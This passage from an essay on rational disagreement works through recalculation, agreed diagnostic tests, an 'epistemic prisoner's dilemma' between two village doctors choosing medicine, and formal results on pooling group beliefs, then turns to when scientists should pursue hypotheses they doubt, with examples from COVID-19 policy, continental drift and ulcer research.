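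When the dispute is over a calculation, the two people can redo it, which helps most if they use a different method. In the restaurant bill case, suppose your first answer was $43, and you now think $43 and $45 equally likely to be right. You do the sum again by a different method, which goes wrong 5% of the time. When it goes wrong, it gives any particular wrong answer a tenth of the time. If you get $43 again, your credence in $43 should rise from 0.5 to more than 0.99. If you instead use the same method, and would repeat an earlier slip half the time, it should rise only to about 0.66.

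Going through the other person's reasoning also helps. In *Two to tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found that people who asked their partners what their estimates were based on yielded more to their partners, and gained more accuracy, than people who explained their own estimates. Someone who asks may learn of a fact or a step they had missed, instead of repeating reasons they already know.

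If neither a record nor a recalculation is available, the two sides can agree on a test. Suppose one village doctor is 99% sure a patient has malaria, the other is 99% sure it is bird flu, and both accept that a blood test comes back positive for 90% of malaria patients and 10% of bird-flu patients. The first doctor thinks a positive result is about 89% likely. A positive result would raise the second doctor's credence in malaria from 1% to 8.3%, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.1%. So the first doctor expects the second's credence to rise to 7.4% on average, and expects no change on average in their own. The second doctor expects the first's credence to fall from 99% to 92.6% on average. Each expects the test to move the other towards their own view, so both have a reason to accept it. If three independent tests are all positive, the second doctor should be 88% sure of malaria.

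The two sides have to agree on the 90% and the 10% beforehand. In the example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a doctor who saw a surprising proportion of positive results decided that the test was useless. A doctor who has already written the figures down can still say this, but will have to admit to having been wrong about the test. The agreement does not help if both sides predict the same result, and it helps little if the result hardly bears on the main dispute, as with the questions about AI.

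When two doctors disagree, a test can show that one was wrong about the disease without showing that the doctor reasoned badly. Both doctors need to write down their priors, what they think each piece of evidence shows, and the credence they reached, so that a colleague can redo the arithmetic and see whether a credence of 0.9 came from a miscalculation or followed correctly from the doctor's prior.

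## Acting together while the disagreement lasts

Tests and track records take time, so the village doctors may have to choose a medicine before either can show who is right. MBlume turns this choice into a game in *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, where each doctor does what looks best for the villagers and the villagers get half of what they could have had.

### The medicine game

Dr House, whose diagnoses both doctors trust more than their own, knows what the disease is but won't tell them until they have chosen. He puts them in separate rooms. The first doctor, who thinks the disease is malaria, can take 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 units of bird-flu medicine. The second, who thinks it is bird flu, can take 5,000 units of bird-flu medicine or 10,000 units of malaria medicine. All the medicine goes to the same villagers. Suppose one unit treats one patient and there are enough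 patients to use it all.

The first doctor has a credence of 0.99 in malaria, and expects the village to get these numbers of useful units:

| | Second doctor takes 10,000 malaria units | Second doctor takes 5,000 bird-flu units |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor takes 5,000 malaria units | 14,850 | 5,000 |
| First doctor takes 10,000 bird-flu units | 10,000 | 150 |

In the top left cell, for example, the village has 15,000 units of malaria medicine, which the first doctor thinks is 99% likely to be useful. In both columns, the first doctor expects 4,850 more useful units from taking the malaria medicine. The second doctor's table is the same with the diseases exchanged. So each doctor takes the medicine they think is useful, and the village gets 5,000 useful units. If each had taken the medicine they thought was probably useless, the village would have had 10,000 useful units whichever disease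 it was, which both doctors would have preferred.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. The prisoners care only about themselves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who rationally pursue any goals at all can end up in the same position. The doctors are in it even though they share a goal. Goodwill doesn't help them, because each expects the other to be grateful once House reveals the diagnosis, whereas a prisoner who informs knows that the other will suffer for it.

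### How much conciliation removes the dilemma

Let p be a doctor's credence in their own diagnosis. The smaller package adds 5,000 × p expected useful units and the larger one adds 10,000 × (1 − p). The smaller one is better when

5,000p > 10,000(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

The dilemma exists only while both doctors are more than 2/3 sure. A doctor who is less sure than that will take the larger package even without trust or agreement. The threshold depends on the relative size of the packages. If the larger one were more than 99 times the size of the smaller one, even doctors who were 99% sure would take it.

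If both doctors followed the equal weight view, they would move to 0.5 and the dilemma would disappear. It would also disappear if each moved only a third of the way towards the other's credence. Each would then have a credence of about 2/3 in their own diagnosis. In the advice experiments, people moved 37% of the way on average towards an adviser with a neutral description, which would be just enough, but Yaniv's students moved only 27%. Doctors who update by Bayes' rule need a much higher opinion of each other. A doctor who starts at 0.99 falls to 2/3 only if they think the colleague's diagnoses are right about 98% of the time.

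It may not help if only one doctor conciliates. Suppose the first drops to 60% confidence in malaria and the second stays 99% sure of bird flu. The first then takes 10,000 units of bird-flu medicine and the second takes another 5,000. The village has no malaria medicine, even though the first doctor still thinks malaria is more likely.

MBlume thinks the doctors should do better than this by sharing their evidence until they reach one credence. If that credence is above 2/3 for either disease, they should take 15,000 units of the medicine for that disease, and otherwise 10,000 units of each. The threshold is still 2/3 because, if p is their credence in the disease, 15,000p is greater than 10,000 only when p is greater than 2/3.

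### Trusting a colleague you think irrational

One commenter replied that because the first doctor has already concluded that the colleague is irrational, the doctor can't trust the colleague to choose sensibly and should at least secure the 5,000 units.

This objection assumes that a bad reasoner is less likely to take the larger package. Experiments on the ordinary prisoner's dilemma give some reason to doubt it. Healy, in *Epistemic Experiments*, asked players what they wanted and what they expected, and found that many who cooperated did so knowing they would get an outcome they liked less. But the colleague's likelihood of cooperating doesn't matter here, because the first doctor expects 4,850 more useful units from the malaria medicine even if the colleague is certain to cooperate. Another commenter said they would persuade the colleague to take the larger package and then break the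 agreement.

The first doctor has a reason to cooperate only if the colleague's choice depends on theirs. The Alignment Forum's entry *Epistemic prisoner's dilemma* likewise gives only two ways out of the dilemma. Either each doctor takes the other's beliefs into account, or the two know their choices are correlated. The first doctor thinks the colleague's cooperation gains 9,850 units (14,850 − 5,000) and their own loses 4,850. So they should cooperate if doing so makes the colleague more likely to cooperate by over 4,850/9,850, or 49 percentage points. A commenter gave the rule as 50 points, which is exact for a doctor who is certain. For a doctor with a credence of 0.8, the threshold is only 29 points, so partial conciliation makes cooperation easier to justify even when it doesn't remove the dilemma.

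Distrust matters more here. The doctors' choices may be correlated because they reason alike, but their disagreement is some evidence that they don't reason alike. However, someone can reason badly about one subject and well about another. MBlume asked whether a commenter could persuade a young-earth creationist, who believes that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter thought so, but was less confident about a case where the payoffs depended on the age of the Earth.

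The doctors can also make their choices depend on each other's earlier choices. If they played three rounds, and the colleague responded to a betrayal by taking the smaller package from then on, the first doctor would expect 30,000 units from cooperating throughout and 24,850 from betraying at once. But the first doctor would expect 34,850 from cooperating twice and betraying in the last round, and so would still have a reason to betray then.

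Another suggestion was for the first doctor to take the 10,000 bird-flu units and threaten to destroy them unless the colleague has 10,000 malaria units to trade. The colleague, who is 99% sure of bird flu, then expects 10,000 useful units from cooperating and 4,950 from refusing. But the threat works only if the colleague believes that a doctor who wants to save the villagers would destroy medicine that might save them.

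The objection is much stronger in a smaller village. Suppose there are 8,000 patients, so any units beyond 8,000 go to waste. If both doctors cooperate, they save everyone. If the first takes the malaria medicine while the colleague cooperates, the first expects to save 7,920, so betraying a cooperative colleague no longer helps. But if the first cooperates and the colleague doesn't, the first expects to save only 80. Cooperating is therefore best only if the first doctor is more than 98.4% sure that the colleague will cooperate too.

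*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) analyses a game in which players doubt each other's honesty. When trust is low, the game works like a prisoner's dilemma, and players become less willing to cooperate if their partner is more willing. When trust is higher, a more willing partner makes them more willing too.

### Choosing as a group

The doctors could avoid the game by adopting a rule that turns their two opinions into one order. The simplest rule gives the group a credence that is a weighted average of theirs and picks the order with the highest expected number of useful units. This rule respects every unanimous preference. If the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the group's expected value for any order f is

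E(f) = w₁ · E₁(f) + w₂ · E₂(f)

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected values by each doctor's own credences. If both doctors expect more from one order than from another, so does the group. Both prefer 10,000 of each medicine to 5,000 of each, so the group will never order the latter.

The equation works because the doctors agree on the value of each outcome. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example in which values differ too. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each gives winning a value of 1, losing and dying −5, and not fighting 0. Each is 85% sure he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel and wants to fight. But whoever wins, the average of their two values is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, compared with 0 for not fighting. Although both men want the duel, a group that averages their values will reject it however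 likely it thinks each man is to win.

Changing the rule doesn't solve this in general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups whose beliefs depend only on their members' beliefs, and whose values depend only on their members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief all its members share and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group always adopts the same member's credences, meets these conditions.

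Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar results in Savage's theory. Under the strictest unanimity condition and some technical assumptions, no rule works unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. The exception for identical utilities covers the village doctors.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin tried to avoid the conflict by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world. In the least restrictive version of this theory the conflict disappears, but then nobody can work out the members' credences from their preferences, for the same reason that nobody could work out the doctors' credences from their orders.

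Gilboa and colleagues think the unanimity condition is at fault. The gentlemen agree about the duel only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite values, which is no reason for a group to endorse it. They require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the options' outcomes. They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its credences are a weighted sum of its members' credences and its values a weighted sum of their values. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test: whether a single belief could justify everyone's preference. No belief about who will win could make both gentlemen want to fight, since each needs to be more than 5/6 sure of winning. The doctors' preference for 10,000 units of each medicine passes, because that order is better on any belief about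 the disease.

Averaging credences can lose information even when values are the same. Suppose a drug works in the first and third of three equally likely possibilities, but not in the second. One doctor's tests have ruled out the third, and the other's have ruled out the first. Each gives the drug a 50% chance of working, so the average is 50%. If they compared results, they would know the drug is useless. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of objection to the condition of Gilboa and colleagues, and adds that anyone who knew the members' credences well enough to apply the condition could already see what each had ruled out.

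Averaged credences also don't follow Bayes' rule. The village doctors' credences in malaria are 0.99 and 0.01, which average 0.5. If a test that is 90% accurate for both diseases indicates malaria, the group should move to 0.9 and order 15,000 units of malaria medicine. But if the doctors update separately before averaging, they reach about 0.999 and 0.083, which average 0.54, so they order 10,000 units of each medicine.

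Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that if a group updates by Bayes' rule and meets some mild conditions, it must combine its members' credences geometrically. With equal weights, the group multiplies the members' credences in each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The doctors then reach 0.9 whether they combine their credences before or after the test. The rule also gives the right answer about the useless drug.

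But geometric pooling can override an agreement for no good reason. Suppose two doctors have no private information, only different priors. One gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The drug works in the first and third, so both doctors think it has a 60% chance of working, but the geometric rule gives 53%. The doctors would therefore need to know whether they disagree because of different information or different priors before they could choose between the rules.

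### Who gets the weight

Both rules need weights, and Gilboa and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine them or even prevent one member from having all the weight. If the first doctor has weight w in a plain average, the group's credence in malaria is 0.01 + 0.98w. The group orders 15,000 units of malaria medicine when w is above about 0.67, 15,000 units of bird-flu medicine when w is below about 0.33, and 10,000 units of each in between.

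The first doctor expects 14,850 useful units from a weight above 0.67 and 150 from one below 0.33, and the second doctor expects the reverse. A weight is a judgement of how reliable someone is, so each doctor will defend a high weight for themselves by claiming to be the better diagnostician. If their only evidence for this is that the other has got this disease wrong, they are repeating the original dispute and breaking Independence.

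The new dispute is still easier to settle, because the doctors only need to agree that neither should have more than about two-thirds of the weight. A doctor who thinks they deserve 95% should still accept 50%, because that brings 10,000 useful units, compared with 5,000 if they refuse to agree. The doctors could also use their records to fix the weights before seeing any patients, when neither knows whose diagnosis the weights will favour.

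Institutions often do something similar. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) describe how panels that assess research proposals for the European Union may average their members' scores. They point out that experts who agree to a plain average act as if they were peers.

### Working on a hypothesis without believing it

The doctors have to send one order, but researchers can divide the work and follow several hypotheses at once. Cocchiaro and Trpin discuss two epidemiologists who disagreed in public in the first months of COVID-19. Johan Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson led Imperial College's COVID-19 team and advised the British government. They had roughly the same data, at first mostly from China and Italy, but they disagreed about what share of infected people would die and whether strict measures, such as closing schools,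 would change the number of deaths much in the long run.

Cocchiaro and Trpin think both scientists had reason to conciliate. Even if the early data allowed more than one reasonable view, the disagreement showed that at least one of the scientists was inaccurate. Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. But much of the research had not yet been peer reviewed, and the colleagues he knew may have shared his background, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

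But a scientific community can benefit when some members stand firm, because a group that agrees too soon may settle on a false theory. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that both pressures are real. Standing firm is easier to defend when new evidence is on its way and when different groups are trying different methods. They think Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to stand firm.

But the benefit to the community comes from what scientists work on, not from how confident they are. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, separates norms of belief from norms of inquiry. A scientist can suspend judgement about a hypothesis because a peer rejects it and still keep collecting evidence about it.

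It can make sense to investigate a hypothesis you think is false. A doctor who is 90% sure that 1,000 sick villagers have malaria rather than bird flu expects to save 900 of them by ordering malaria drugs at once. A conclusive test for bird flu before ordering would let the doctor save all 1,000, so the test would save an expected 100 more lives. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) describes the philosopher C. S. Peirce's similar idea that a hypothesis deserves priority if testing it would be easy, interesting and informative. According to *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), judging whether a theory is worth pursuing is a rough early selection of promising ideas, which needs looser standards than accepting the theory.

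Justin and colleagues tested the distinction in a simulation. Scientists repeatedly choose which of two slot machines to test, where each machine stands for a theory and has an unknown success rate. They share their results, update their credences, and then tell each other their new credences. When everyone tested only the machine they thought best, groups did better if their members stood firm. When scientists explored more, conciliation did not harm the group.

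Suppose an old drug cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%. There is about a one in six chance that the new drug will cure four or fewer of its first ten patients. If every doctor then prescribes only the drug that looks better, nobody will try the new one again and the mistake will last. Doctors who disagree with the majority prevent this, but so does a doctor who accepts the majority's view but keeps testing the new drug.

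In some models, sharing opinions also helps scientists who have seen different evidence. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) simulates the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. Scientists who observe gases favour the phlogiston theory, and those who measure mass favour the oxygen theory. The groups stay divided until they tell each other how strongly they support each theory. The scientists who observe gases then come to favour oxygen too, while those who measure mass hardly change their minds.

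Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, argues that scientists should treat an opponent's research as possibly fruitful and keep exchanging criticism with the people doing it. Those who know a subject well enough to judge whether both sides are rational have usually taken a side, so Šešelja suggests relying on outward signs, such as how long the dispute has lasted and how many experts are on each side.

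Her examples are theories that scientists dropped too early. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and others had suggested mechanisms for it by the late 1920s. But many North American geologists ridiculed the idea, and researchers largely abandoned it until the 1960s. Doctors gave up the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a large 1954 study that used a method already known to be unreliable. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium in the 1980s. In 1983, an Australian conference rejected their results while accepting 56 of the 67 abstracts it received.

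Both of these theories turned out to be right, and the examples don't show how many other theories were rightly abandoned. But Šešelja argues that both were worth pursuing on the evidence available at the time, so her case doesn't rest only on hindsight.

Giesecke and Ferguson were also advising governments, and a government's choice is more like the doctors' order than like research. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite studies that found people in Sweden would have suffered much less harm under stricter measures, though they note that trying two strategies may have taught people something useful for later pandemics. Each scientist could have continued his own research while giving his government a credence that took the other's view into account.
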